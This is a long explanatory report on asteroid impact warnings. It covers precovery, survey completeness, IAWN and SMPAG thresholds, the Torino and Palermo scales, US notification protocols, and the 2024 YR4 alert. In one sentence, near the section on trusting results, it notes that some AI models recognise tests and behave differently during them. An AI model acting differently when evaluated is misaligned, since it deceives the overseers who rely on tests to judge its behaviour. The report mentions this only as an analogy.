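Astronomers can sometimes shrink the line of possible positions without new observations by finding the asteroid in images taken before its discovery, which is called precovery. A position from years earlier constrains the asteroid's orbital period far more tightly than a few more nights of observations can.

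An old image can help astronomers rule out an impact even if the asteroid isn't in it. They calculate where the asteroid would have been when the image was taken if it were on a collision course. If the image is sensitive enough to show the asteroid and that spot is empty, the asteroid isn't on that course. *Dozens of virtual impactor orbits eliminated* describes a project that ruled out many possible impacts by searching the archive of a large camera in Chile.

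Searchers can mistake a faint star, electronic noise or another asteroid in an old survey image for the asteroid they are looking for, which is barely visible. Because a position from years ago has so much influence on the calculated orbit, one wrong identification could produce a very precise but incorrect orbit, leading to a false alarm or a false all-clear.

Deen and Lam (2026), in *2024 YR4*, show what careful vetting involves. When they published, an Earth impact was no longer a concern, but the asteroid still seemed to have about a 4 percent chance of hitting the Moon in 2032. They searched images from 2016, the only earlier approach when the asteroid was bright enough for most surveys to detect. They removed faint stars by comparing these images with deeper ones of the same areas. For each remaining signal near the line of possible positions, they calculated an orbit and checked whether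 the asteroid appeared where that orbit predicted in the other images. Only one signal passed consistently. They then ran an automated search along the whole line and estimated that a match this strong had about a 1 in 200 million chance of occurring by coincidence.

The match implied that the asteroid would pass about 22,000 km from the Moon's center. Deen and Lam still called the match a candidate and suggested confirming it when the asteroid returns in 2028. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) reports that James Webb Space Telescope observations from February 2026 rule out an impact on Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years. That result is consistent with the 2016 match but does not prove it.

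### What the surveys have found and missed

Astronomers can calculate an impact probability only for an object they have found. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026) reports that they have found about 95 percent of asteroids around 1 km across, 40 percent of those between 140 m and 1 km, and 10 percent of those between 45 and 140 m. The last group includes objects that could destroy a city, so the lack of a current warning is weak evidence that no such object is heading for Earth.

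Estimates of the share of near-Earth asteroids already discovered vary because nobody can count the undiscovered ones. For asteroids above 1 km, the Global Challenges Foundation reports 96 percent, but *Parameter resolution of near-Earth asteroids using LISA* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found only 88 percent. With 878 of these asteroids found, about 40 are still missing by the first estimate and about 120 by the second. For objects above 140 m, *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) averages several estimates to reach 46 percent. Sizes are also uncertain because astronomers usually infer them from brightness by assuming how much light the surface reflects. If an asteroid is darker than they assume, they will underestimate its size.

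The same paper argues that the missing objects are probably "known unknowns", with orbits much like those of the asteroids already found. Their orbits could differ substantially only if a bias in the surveys had gone unnoticed throughout the history of asteroid discovery.

Ground-based surveys have a well-known bias. They work at night and can't search the sky near the Sun, so an asteroid coming from that direction can arrive unseen, as the Chelyabinsk object did. NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, partly to address this. It will operate about 1.5 million km from Earth in the direction of the Sun. According to UCLA, it will be able to look as close as 45 degrees from the Sun, which will reduce the blind spot but not remove it. The telescope detects heat, so it can also find asteroids that reflect little light. NASA (2026) reported in October that the spacecraft's sunshade was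 ready. JPL expects a launch no earlier than September 2027, followed by a five-year survey to find at least two-thirds of NEOs larger than 140 m.

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile began its ten-year survey in June 2026 and will photograph the whole southern sky every few nights, according to UW News' *Rubin Observatory begins landmark 10-year timelapse of night sky* (2026). *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025) forecasts that the survey will discover about 127,000 NEOs, while UW News (2026) puts the number of new ones at nearly 90,000. Either would at least triple the number known.

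That growth had not shown up by mid-November. ESA's count of known near-Earth asteroids had risen by about 1,150 since the start of July, roughly the same pace as in 2025. Delayed reporting may be part of the reason, since Rubin submitted a large batch of discoveries from mid-2025 only months later. The batch included more than 11,000 new asteroids, but only 33 were near-Earth objects.

The low proportion could become a problem for follow-up. The confirmation page is manageable for now because astronomers already know most of the distant asteroids that current surveys can see. Rubin will detect much fainter ones, and *A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects* warns that, under the current scoring rule, most of Rubin's candidates would be undiscovered asteroids from the main belt between Mars and Jupiter. The paper proposes a scoring method that cuts the share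 of false candidates on today's page from 32 to 22 percent while catching as many true NEOs.

ESA's Flyeye telescope is further behind. It is only 1 m across but covers more than 200 times the area of the full Moon in one exposure. In June 2025, ESA (2025) announced the telescope's first images, taken at a test site in Matera, Italy. As of late 2024, ESA planned to install it on a mountain in Sicily in 2026 and commission it in 2027.

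### Why astronomers can trust the result

Gravity determines almost all of an asteroid's motion, and astronomers can calculate its effects decades ahead. The main complication for small asteroids is the Yarkovsky effect, a slight push that an asteroid gets as it gives off heat absorbed from the Sun. This push can change the asteroid's path over many years, and astronomers often can't measure it for a newly found object. They also know much less about the damage an asteroid would do than about where it is going. When IAWN issued its warning about 2024 YR4, the asteroid's estimated size ranged from 40 to 90 m, and the damage from an impact would be very different at each end of that range.

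The data are mostly open, so an outsider can repeat the calculation and a rival state can check it with its own telescopes. But Meerkat's alerts go only to registered users, and Deen and Lam needed permission to use some of the 2016 images.

Actual impacts also test the predictions. By July 2026 astronomers had discovered 12 objects shortly before they hit Earth. ESA's record of Meerkat's performance covers eight impacts since the system began operating. For seven of them, Meerkat sent its first alert before the impact, within nine minutes of the observations appearing online. For the eighth, the observations went online only about nine hours after the object had hit. These were small objects on their final approach, so they test predictions made in the last few hours better than forecasts made years ahead.

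Finally, an asteroid follows the same orbit whether or not anyone is observing it, and astronomers can publish their methods and thresholds without helping it avoid detection. Some AI models can recognize a test and behave differently during it, so evaluators can't assume that a model will behave the same way outside the test.

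## When is an asteroid warning issued, and what must it say?

IAWN has committed to warning of any asteroid more than 10 m across that has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth. Emergency planning on the ground and space mission planning have stricter thresholds. A warning should describe the asteroid and the next observations, and give the date and probability of the possible impact. The international checklist does not include a damage estimate.

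### The three thresholds

SMPAG accepted all three thresholds at a meeting in Vienna on 1 February 2017. The chairs of IAWN and SMPAG submitted them to COPUOS's Scientific and Technical Subcommittee in a paper dated the next day.

| Action | Impact probability | Size | Time until impact | Brightness used if the size is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Above 1% | Over 10 m | No limit | Magnitude 28 |
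| Planning on the ground should begin | Above 10% | Over 20 m | Within 20 years | Magnitude 27 |
| SMPAG starts planning mission options | Above 1% | Over 50 m | Within 50 years | Magnitude 26 |

SMPAG's report describes 1 percent as a compromise between being alarmist and warning too late for anyone to act. It adds that governments and ordinary people can understand the figure, and that an alert shows IAWN is working. The last reason makes some sense because the network could otherwise go many years without contacting the governments it serves.

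Neither SMPAG's report nor the United Nations paper includes a calculation showing why the figure should be 1 percent rather than 0.3 or 3 percent, for example. Astronomers already used 1 percent as a dividing line on the Torino scale, so it may have been chosen partly because it was familiar.

The limit is 10 m because a larger object could produce a blast that causes damage on the ground, or drop fragments. SMPAG chose 10 percent for ground planning because planners need a risk corridor to know which places should prepare, and it expected astronomers to be able to determine one by the time the impact probability reached that level. The 50-year limit for missions allows time to send a spacecraft to study the asteroid first. The spacecraft could leave a radio transponder there to help astronomers track the orbit more precisely.

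IAWN is responsible for acting on the first threshold and SMPAG on the third, but no group is assigned to act on the second. States left this gap in 2013, when they dropped the proposed group of disaster planners. In February 2026, IAWN's steering committee discussed how the exercise at the 2027 Planetary Defense Conference could help narrow it by using a fictional asteroid with an impact probability above 10 percent, so that emergency agencies would have to take part.

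IAWN and SMPAG do not appear to have revised the numbers. SMPAG's members discussed them again in October 2017, and the final report followed a year later. In October 2025 SMPAG listed the work as "Completed and applied", and SMPAG's *Documents and presentations*, updated in February 2026, still carried version 1.0 of the report. After the first real alert, SMPAG's chair repeated the same criteria at an October 2025 IAWN meeting (IAWN, 2025), and the steering committee's February 2026 summary records no new ones. The committee decided that a predicted impact on the Moon does not require a formal alert, although a threat to people there might justify a higher level of notification.

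### Why brightness stands in for size

Astronomers usually infer a new asteroid's size from its brightness, so each threshold has an equivalent in absolute magnitude, H. This is the brightness corrected for distance, on a scale where higher numbers mean fainter objects. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, give the formula for converting it to a diameter:

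diameter = 1,329 km × 10^(−H/5) ÷ √albedo

Albedo, a measure of how much sunlight the surface reflects, is usually unknown for a new object and greatly affects the size estimate. At magnitude 26, the formula gives a diameter of about 48 m for an albedo of 0.03, 22 m for 0.15 and 13 m for 0.40.

SMPAG assumed a very dark surface when it equated magnitude 26 with a diameter of 50 m. It did so to be cautious about objects that might need a space mission, and because a NASA space telescope had found many dark asteroids. As a result, some objects that meet the mission threshold on brightness alone will be less than half the stated 50 m.

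The magnitude equivalent of IAWN's own size threshold is less cautious. Magnitude 28 corresponds to a diameter of 10 m only if the albedo is about 0.11. An asteroid 15 m across with an albedo of 0.03 would be fainter than magnitude 28, so it would not qualify for a warning until someone measured its size another way. The inconsistency comes from using whole-number magnitudes, which SMPAG acknowledges is a compromise.

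An asteroid's brightness is a better guide to its mass than to its size. Chesley and colleagues point out that, at a given brightness, darker asteroids tend to be larger but less dense, and the two effects partly cancel out. They could therefore estimate most masses to within a factor of about two from brightness alone. This also makes energy estimates more reliable, since an asteroid's energy depends on its mass and speed.

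### The Torino scale, for the public

The three thresholds determine when organizations act. Astronomers also use two scales to describe how serious a possible impact is, one for the public and one for themselves.

On the public Torino scale, level 0 means no hazard and level 1 means a routine discovery. Levels 2 to 4 merit astronomers' attention, levels 5 to 7 are threatening, and levels 8 to 10 mean a collision is certain. Levels 3 and 4 both require at least a 1 percent chance of impact, but the expected damage is local at level 3 and regional at level 4.

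Richard Binzel, the MIT astronomer who created the scale, told Adler (2005), in *Impact risk scale revised*, that in its first years warnings of very unlikely impacts had frightened people, the opposite of what he intended. Donald Yeomans of JPL thought the warnings also hurt NASA's credibility, because the public saw the agency predict an impact one day and withdraw it the next.

In 2005 a working group of the International Astronomical Union rewrote the descriptions of the levels on the Torino scale. Level 2 had been described as "meriting concern", but the new description says that astronomers should pay attention and the public has no reason to. According to CNEOS, the current descriptions of levels 1 to 4 all say that new observations will probably return the object to level 0. Binzel told Rayl (2005) that the original scale had not distinguished objects of interest to astronomers from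 those that should interest the public.

Brian Marsden of the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics thought any useful scale had to show how uncertain the asteroid's orbit was. He proposed dividing the time astronomers had tracked an object by the time left until its first possible impact, and ignoring any case with a ratio below 0.01. He said this would have avoided the scare over Apophis in December 2004, when its rating changed from day to day. But astronomers had discovered Apophis about six months earlier, and the possible impact was about 24 years away. Counting from discovery, the ratio was about 0.02, so his rule would not have dismissed it.

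High ratings are rare. Deen and Lam count only two asteroids that rose above level 1 before 2024: Apophis, which reached level 4 for a week in 2004, and 2004 VD17, which stayed at level 2 for three months in 2006.

Under the Torino scale's wording, an asteroid at level 3 or 4 merits attention from the public and officials only if the encounter is less than a decade away. IAWN's threshold has no time limit, so IAWN could notify every government about an asteroid that, by the Torino wording, does not yet need their attention.

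The conflict is reversed for small objects. Chesley and colleagues note that any impact with less than 1 megaton of energy scores 0 on the Torino scale, even if it is certain. NASA's *Lessons Learned 2024 YR4* (2025) puts the Chelyabinsk explosion at about 0.5 megatons, with damage to more than 7,200 buildings. If astronomers had seen that asteroid coming, it would have scored 0 but qualified for an IAWN warning. An official used to checking the Torino number first might have ignored the warning.

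### The Palermo scale, for specialists

Chesley and colleagues designed the Palermo scale for astronomers who have to decide which of many unlikely impacts to investigate first. It compares one possible impact with the background risk, which is the chance that any asteroid at least as energetic will hit Earth before the same date. The formula is:

Palermo value = log₁₀ [impact probability ÷ (background frequency per year × years until impact)]

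background frequency per year = 0.03 × E^(−0.8), where E is the impact energy in megatons

The scale is logarithmic, so each increase of one represents a factor of ten. According to *The Palermo Technical Impact Hazard Scale*, a NASA guide, a value of −2 means the predicted impact is 1 percent as likely as a background impact in the same period. A value of 0 means the two are equally likely, and +2 means the predicted impact is 100 times as likely.

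An asteroid might have an impact energy of 8 megatons and a 3 percent chance of hitting Earth in 8 years. These values are close to those for 2024 YR4 when its odds of impact peaked, which Astronomy's *Asteroid 2024 YR4's odds of hitting Earth in 2032* gives as 7.7 megatons and 3.1 percent.

- Background frequency: 0.03 × 8^(−0.8) ≈ 0.00568 per year
- Background risk over 8 years: 0.00568 × 8 ≈ 0.0455
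- Ratio: 0.03 ÷ 0.0455 ≈ 0.66
- Palermo value: log₁₀ 0.66 ≈ −0.18

This asteroid is about two-thirds as likely to hit Earth as all asteroids of at least that impact energy combined over the same eight years, which is extremely high for a single object. By contrast, ESA's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026) reports that none of the asteroids added to its risk list in 2025 and still on it had a Palermo scale value above −3.

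The Palermo value depends heavily on the background frequency. The formula implies an impact of 8 megatons or more about every 176 years, but Farnocchia's JPL slides, *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (2025), put the average interval between impacts of that asteroid's size at about 5,000 years. At that rate, the background risk over eight years falls to 0.0016, the ratio rises to about 19, and the Palermo value becomes about +1.3, which puts the asteroid's risk far above the background instead of slightly below it. The scale still ranks asteroids well, but its zero point is a poor guide to when the public should worry.

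The Palermo scale also accounts for the time until impact, which the Torino scale leaves out. Chesley and colleagues illustrate this with Eros, a very large asteroid that might have about a one in a million chance of hitting Earth roughly a million years from now. The impact would be catastrophic, but its Palermo value is only −3.9 because the background risk over a million years is far higher.

### What a warning should contain

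SMPAG's report has a checklist for warning messages, to follow as needed and as the information becomes available. The main items are:

- the asteroid's name, size and brightness
- who discovered it, and its history of observations
- its predicted path, with the date, time and distance of closest approach
- a description of the risk in ordinary words, without statistics
- any hazard to satellites and other equipment in space
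- planned observations, including radar, and whether amateurs will be able to see the object
- where to find authoritative information

The report also includes a sample message about a fictional 120 m asteroid with a 4 percent chance of hitting the Pacific near southern California. The message uses dates that don't exist, 31 November 2017 for the discovery and 31 September 2028 for the impact, presumably so that nobody mistakes it for a real warning.

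The sample covers the astronomy well. It names the telescopes that confirmed the orbit, gives the date of the next radar observations and reports that SMPAG has begun to study possible missions. It is less useful to a mayor or an emergency manager, because it has no estimate of the damage and no advice about what to do. It also omits the plain-language description of the risk that the checklist calls for, so readers must judge for themselves whether 4 percent is high.

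A message must also explain how an alert ends, which the 2017 thresholds do not cover. In its final notice on 2024 YR4, IAWN (2025) explains that it issues a new notification if the probability drops below 1 percent. This rule is sensible because most alerts will end that way, and a government that has started to prepare needs to know when it can stop.

### How a warning travels through the US government

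UNOOSA passes IAWN's warning to each member state, which must then get it to the right officials. The *Report on Near-Earth Object Impact Threat Emergency Protocols* (2021) describes the steps the United States would follow. It comes from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies.

CNEOS first calculates the orbit and the impact probability. NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office leads the assessment of possible damage. If the case meets the criteria, NASA's administrator notifies contacts in this order:

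1. the National Security Council
2. the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy
3. the National Military Command Center
4. US Strategic Command
5. US Space Command
6. the State Department
7. the Department of Homeland Security, if the impact would affect US territory
8. US Northern Command
9. US Indo-Pacific Command

NASA sends the notices by both email and telephone. It checks the contact list every year and completed the first check in December 2020. These checks matter because the system might sit unused for a decade, and an out-of-date phone number could delay a warning by hours.

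NASA does not need White House approval before it informs other federal agencies. The council made this explicit mainly for cases with only hours of warning, when waiting for permission could use up that time. It also recommended calling emergency managers first in such cases.

When there is more time, NASA sends a formal notice only after experts validate the early probability estimates. The council recognized that the public would already know about the asteroid by then, because the data are open. Officials may therefore hear about a threat from the news before the notice arrives.

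The US template is more useful to decision-makers than the SMPAG sample. It opens with six short entries: the impact probability, the date and time, the risk corridor, the approximate size, the expected damage, and whether preventing the impact is feasible. It then explains what remains uncertain, how astronomers could reduce the uncertainty, and when the object will disappear from view. NASA also attaches answers to common questions for duty officers who have to decide whom to call and how quickly.

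When the protocols came out, their contact list omitted the Department of Energy, whose laboratories study how to deflect asteroids, although the council suggested adding it. Their guidance on which congressional committees to inform was also incomplete. The council also recommended holding a national or senior-level exercise by the end of 2025.

### Is a fixed cutoff good enough?

IAWN issues a warning at a 1 percent chance of impact for both a 60 m asteroid and a 600 m asteroid. But if they have the same density and speed, the larger one carries 1,000 times as much energy. Chesley and colleagues measure the threat from a single object by multiplying its impact probability by its energy. By this measure, a 600 m asteroid with a 0.01 percent chance of impact has ten times the expected energy of a 60 m asteroid with a 1 percent chance, yet only the smaller one qualifies for a warning.

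Six years before SMPAG adopted its thresholds, Mark Boslough of Sandia National Laboratories proposed an alternative in *Impact Decision Support Diagrams* (2011). He objected that the Torino scale rates how serious a threat is but doesn't specify what to do about it. He would plot each asteroid by its impact probability, its size and the time left before the possible impact, using a deliberately high estimate of size to allow for error. Experts would divide the chart into regions in advance and assign each a recommended action, such as studying the asteroid, building a spacecraft or launching one. The recommendation would change as new observations moved the asteroid from one region to another.

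*Global Asteroid Risk Analysis* (2014) makes a related case for a response procedure that depends on the asteroid's characteristics, the time to react and the risk to the population. SMPAG's members had heard this kind of argument before they chose the simpler design. Their document list for February 2016 includes a talk titled "Utilizing risks to define thresholds".

SMPAG defends its thresholds as "simple and easy to understand", which is a good defense because agencies from rival countries had to accept the numbers by consensus. They could agree on 1 percent without first agreeing on how many deaths justify a mission or whose cities matter most. Under Boslough's chart, they would face such questions at every boundary, and he left the boundaries for experts to settle later. Anyone can also check a single percentage against the probabilities that the three centers publish. Any comparable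 threshold for AI would need a measurement that outsiders could check as easily.

Poor data on size are another reason to keep the rule simple. The estimate of 40 to 90 m for 2024 YR4 meant an elevenfold range in energy. A threshold based on expected damage would have relied on an estimate at least that uncertain, since damage also depends on where the asteroid lands. Chesley and colleagues warned in 2002 that computed impact probabilities could also be wrong by a factor of ten or more, though the error was usually much smaller. Cross-checks between the centers help, but an asteroid at 0.9 percent may be no safer than one at 1.1 percent.

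A fixed cutoff is probably the right choice for issuing warnings, but one cutoff for every size above 10 m is too crude. IAWN could add a lower cutoff, perhaps 0.1 percent, for asteroids larger than about 300 m. Neither SMPAG nor Boslough proposes this. The rule would still fit in a table, and the lower cutoff would rarely trigger a warning because astronomers have already found most of the largest asteroids. The US protocols already take size into account for missions. Under them, a 50 m object is expected to meet the test for serious harm only over a populated part of the United States, while a 300 m object is expected to meet it anywhere in the world.

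The cutoff also doesn't account for when astronomers can next see the asteroid. Suppose an asteroid fades from view with an impact probability of 0.9 percent and won't be visible again for four years. The probability will stay at 0.9 percent unless someone finds the asteroid in old images, so governments will receive no formal warning while the time for building a spacecraft runs out. The US report estimates that even a well-defined reconnaissance spacecraft would take at least three years to prepare for launch. Allowing IAWN to warn early when an asteroid is about to fade from view would solve this problem, although IAWN would have to use more judgment.

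For small asteroids, the 1 percent threshold could produce too many warnings. If the calculated probabilities are accurate, about one in a hundred asteroids that reach 1 percent will hit Earth. Farnocchia uses this reasoning to estimate that an asteroid of 2024 YR4's size should reach 1 percent about once every 50 years. For 10 m asteroids, the rates in Chesley and colleagues' 2002 paper imply an impact every three or four years. If surveys found all the asteroids of this size early enough, IAWN would have to issue more than 20 warnings a year and would later withdraw nearly all of them. Even if the true impact rate is a tenth of that, IAWN would have to issue two or three warnings a year.

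Surveys currently detect most objects this small only in the last hours before impact, if at all, which keeps the number of warnings down. *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (2010) suggests judging newly listed asteroids partly by how often real impacts occur compared with how often monitoring systems find new threats. That could help journalists put a new listing in perspective, but an average is a weak basis for deciding whether to warn about a particular asteroid. As telescopes improve, IAWN may have to raise the 10 m limit, or send notices about small objects only to the countries in the risk corridor.

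## What happened in the first real alert, for asteroid 2024 YR4?

On 29 January 2025, IAWN warned the United Nations that the asteroid 2024 YR4 had a 1.3 percent chance of hitting Earth in December 2032. It withdrew the warning 26 days later. Both notices reached the member states by the agreed route. SMPAG met twice to discuss the asteroid but put off planning a mission until astronomers knew more.

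The fullest account is *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review that NASA commissioned. Borzych interviewed 36 specialists and drew on about 900 emails. He was a US Air Force colonel on a fellowship at NASA's planetary defense office, so the review is partly the office's judgment of its own work. Its dates and figures mostly match those of the other organizations involved.

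| Date | Event | Chance of impact |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | A telescope in Chile discovers the asteroid | About 0.05% |
| 21 January 2025 | The probability is still rising | 0.55% (JPL) |
| 27 January | All three centers agree that it has passed the threshold | Above 1% |
| 29 January | IAWN notifies UNOOSA and SMPAG | 1.3% |
| 30 January | UNOOSA notifies 193 member states | 1.3% |
| 31 January | SMPAG decides that it is too early to act | 1.3% |
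| 5 February | SMPAG judges mission recommendations premature | 1.6% |
| 18 February | The probability peaks | 3.1% (JPL) |
| 24 February | IAWN gives the all-clear | 0.004% |

### From discovery to 1 percent

ATLAS, a survey that NASA funds, found the asteroid two days after it had passed Earth at about twice the Moon's distance, when it was already growing fainter. Observers in Arizona, Australia and Japan confirmed it within hours, and all three centers soon calculated a small chance of impact on 22 December 2032. Their results differed by less than 20 percent, but that was enough for ESA and NEODyS to rate the asteroid level 1 on the Torino scale while JPL rated it level 0. JPL also moved it to level 1 on 29 December, after two more nights of observations.

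Asteroids reach level 1 two or three times a year and usually drop back quickly, but 2024 YR4 did not. Around 12 January, Davide Farnocchia, who calculates orbits at JPL, told NASA that the impact probability would likely reach 1 percent in late February or early March. It reached 1 percent in about two weeks.

Shortly before asteroid 2024 YR4 reached the 1 percent alert threshold, the monitoring centers disagreed about its chance of hitting Earth. JPL put it at 0.5 percent, NEODyS at 0.89 percent and ESA at 0.99 percent. By 27 January all three put it above 1 percent, and the asteroid rose from level 1 to level 3 on the Torino scale, the highest rating since Apophis.

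IAWN's threshold is a single number, so someone has to decide whose calculation counts. According to SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025), IAWN's steering committee began coordinating the formal notice once the three centers agreed. If ESA's figure alone had counted, a slight rise could have triggered the warning several days earlier. The possible impact was almost eight years away, so the wait did no harm, and it meant that none of the centers would publicly contradict IAWN's first warning.

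### How the warning reached governments

Kelly Fast, who coordinates IAWN and was also NASA's acting planetary defense officer, sent the main notices herself. She notified US agencies first, emailing the White House science office, the Federal Emergency Management Agency, the Space Force, the State Department and others at 8:57 p.m. Washington time on 28 January. She and IAWN's steering committee spent the next day agreeing on the text of the international notice, which she sent to UNOOSA and SMPAG at 9:23 p.m. UNOOSA forwarded it to the member states the following day.

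US officials therefore had formal notice about a day before the UN did. This gave them little advantage, because the centers had been posting the rising probability on public websites and journalists were already writing about it. A day's head start would matter more if only one government could see the underlying data, as could happen with a dangerous AI model.

The notice gave the probability and date of a possible impact, and the asteroid's size as 40 to 90 m. It included diagrams of the orbit and of the asteroid's possible positions on the impact date. It described the places at risk only in general terms and did not show a risk corridor.

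The warning reached member states about three days after the centers agreed. That is quick enough for an impact years away, but IAWN's threshold also covers asteroids only 10 m across. Astronomers may find one of these just hours before it arrives, which would not leave time for a committee to spend a day on the wording.

On 4 February the steering committee decided to write again if the impact probability rose above 10 percent, fell below 1 percent, or was still above 1 percent when the asteroid faded from view around April (IAWN, 2025). An update in the last case would have given governments a final figure to use until astronomers could see the asteroid again in 2028.

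IAWN's manager, Tim Spahr, told a reporter for WBHM's *Astronomers are tracking an asteroid that could hit Earth in 2032* that the notice was also meant to put astronomers on alert to collect as much information as possible. By then, the easiest time to do so had passed. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) shows that the asteroid had already become too faint for small telescopes to measure usefully. Observers need a separate, earlier alert, because the probability of impact may become high enough to justify telling governments too late for them.

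### Why SMPAG did not plan a mission

2024 YR4 clearly met SMPAG's probability and date thresholds for planning mission options. It was unclear whether the asteroid met the 50 m size threshold, because estimates of its size fell on both sides of it.

In such cases SMPAG's rules use brightness instead, with a cutoff at magnitude 26. Three separate estimates put 2024 YR4 at about magnitude 23.9, more than six times as bright as the cutoff. The asteroid had therefore crossed SMPAG's threshold, although SMPAG mentions only the 50 m figure in its public statements.

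SMPAG's steering committee met by video on 31 January. In its statement, SMPAG said it was considering the case because of the threshold, but concluded that it was "too early to take immediate action". The members met in Vienna on 5 February. They had started to discuss activities but judged it "premature" to recommend specific missions. They planned to revisit the case by late April or early May, when the asteroid would fade from view, or earlier if the threat warranted it.

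Crossing the threshold led to meetings and monitoring. This seems to be less than the 2017 rule requires, which is for SMPAG to start planning mission options. Borzych describes the thresholds as recommended guidance, which leaves SMPAG free to decide how to respond when an asteroid crosses one.

The decision also departed from what the members had practiced. Since August 2024 they had met weekly to plan missions against a fictional asteroid, with separate work on trajectories, spacecraft, costs and communication. At the February meeting they continued that exercise but postponed the same work for the real asteroid.

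They had good reasons to wait. Observers expected about three more months of data, and on 4 February Farnocchia reported that the impact probability would likely fall below 0.1 percent by the end of them. He also saw a real possibility that a significant risk would remain. NASA reasoned that planning could start then with little time lost. Three months was only about 3 percent of the time left before the possible impact.

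But there was less time than SMPAG's statements suggested. Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses* describes simulations of a single spacecraft like DART, which NASA crashed into an asteroid in 2022 to change its orbit. One such spacecraft could reliably deflect a 90 m asteroid, but the small change in its path would need ten years to build up, and less than eight years remained. A smaller asteroid would have been easier to deflect, though a hard enough hit might have broken it up.

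NASA engineers later worked out that a reconnaissance spacecraft launched in December 2025 could have reached 2024 YR4 in February 2027, but concluded that nobody could have prepared one that quickly. Space agencies also considered diverting spacecraft already in flight, but found no good candidate. According to IAWN, SMPAG's chair said in October 2025 that acting in 2026 would have been extremely challenging but not necessarily too late.

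Waiting to recommend a mission was the right decision. SMPAG could still have asked for formal paper studies at once, since they cost little and several specialists were already doing them informally. It could also have set a probability at which it would meet early. IAWN had set figures for its own next notices, but SMPAG left the decision to meet early to its members' judgment. If the chance of impact had reached 8 percent in March, members might have had to argue about whether that was high enough. An AI policy that sets a capability threshold but leaves the response vague would create the same problem.

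### The peak and the all-clear

From 9 to 15 February, the full Moon prevented new observations. When observers could see the asteroid again, it had faded so much that they needed larger telescopes. Micheli and colleagues credit IAWN with helping observers share their plans, so that they didn't waste scarce telescope time or depend on a single observatory whose measurements might be biased.

On 18 February the impact probability peaked at 3.07 percent by JPL's calculation, 2.8 percent by ESA's and 2.3 percent by NEODyS's. JPL's figure, which NASA rounded to 3.1, is the best documented. Some accounts give a higher peak; *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Hibberd and Eubanks, 2025), for example, gives 3.2 percent without citing a source. NEODyS's result was a quarter lower than JPL's. The difference had no effect here, but it would have mattered if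 the probability had been near a threshold.

JPL calculated its peak figure after adding just two new positions, one measured in the Canary Islands and one in New Mexico. That same evening, observations from Arizona indicated that the probability would drop to 2.5 percent. It fell below 1 percent on 20 or 21 February, depending on the account. IAWN kept monitoring the asteroid to confirm the drop, then issued the all-clear on 24 February, when the chance of impact was about 1 in 25,000. UNOOSA passed this notice on to the member states too. Faggioli and colleagues date the formal exclusion of a 2032 Earth impact to 8 March.

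Astronomers learned the asteroid's size only after the danger had passed. The James Webb Space Telescope tried to measure it on 8 March, but one of its instruments malfunctioned. A second attempt on 26 March gave a diameter of 60 ± 7 m, so the asteroid was probably above SMPAG's limit. This also favors waiting, because by its planned spring meeting SMPAG would have known the size of the object a mission had to move.

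### The chance of hitting the Moon

As an Earth impact became less likely, the probability of a Moon impact rose to 3.8 percent in spring 2025 and to 4.3 percent after a last Webb observation in May. The asteroid then became too faint to follow, and astronomers did not expect to see it again with ground-based telescopes until 2028.

de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, give the figures behind that probability. In May 2025 the asteroid's predicted position at the 2032 encounter had a standard deviation of 23,000 km. The positions that led to a lunar impact formed a strip 2,630 km wide, centered about 9,800 km from the best estimate, or 0.43 standard deviations. If the possible positions follow a bell curve, the chance of being in the strip is roughly:

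(2,630 ÷ 23,000) × 0.399 × e^(−0.5 × 0.43²) ≈ 4.2 percent

This is close to JPL's figure.

Webb observed the asteroid again on 18 and 26 February 2026. It was the faintest near-Earth object any telescope had detected, so three groups analyzed the images separately to check the result. The new data cut the standard deviation to 720 km and put the nearest edge of the lunar strip about 20,000 km, or 28 standard deviations, from the best estimate. This rules out a lunar impact. The asteroid should pass 22,900 km from the Moon's center, give or take 800 km. The observations also removed a remote chance of an Earth impact in 2047.

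IAWN's steering committee did not yet have this result when it met on 25 and 26 February 2026 and decided not to require formal alerts for impacts beyond Earth. IAWN would still track such asteroids and share what it knew through its website and reports to the UN.

That rule fits IAWN's mandate, but it depends more on where an asteroid would hit than on what it might damage. *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a NASA study, cites estimates that debris from a lunar impact could have raised the number of tiny particles striking objects in low Earth orbit to as much as 1,000 times the normal level for a few days. Satellite operators everywhere would have wanted a warning, and a threshold based on expected harm to satellites would cover such cases, though scientists would find it much harder to calculate.

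### What the agencies learned

The warning system coped with an alert that came at a bad time, but JPL's part of it depended heavily on one person, Farnocchia. Astronomers discovered the asteroid during the Christmas holidays. On 8 January, wildfires forced JPL to evacuate and shut down its servers for the first time in decades. Farnocchia kept working from his home in Idaho, and the two European centers provided a backup. A new US administration took office on 20 January, and The Space Review's *An asteroid’s threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* reports that NASA had to explain the situation to officials at other agencies who were new to their jobs.

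The teams that measure an asteroid's size and composition learned about 2024 YR4 too late. They generally do not watch the centers' risk lists, as observers who refine orbits do, and no automatic system alerted them. They also have less time than those observers because they need an asteroid to be near and bright. Astronomers at NASA's infrared telescope in Hawaii could have observed 2024 YR4 until 2 January, but they did not yet know that it mattered. One of the astronomers who later studied it with the Webb telescope first heard about it on 14 January, from the former astronaut Rusty Schweickart.

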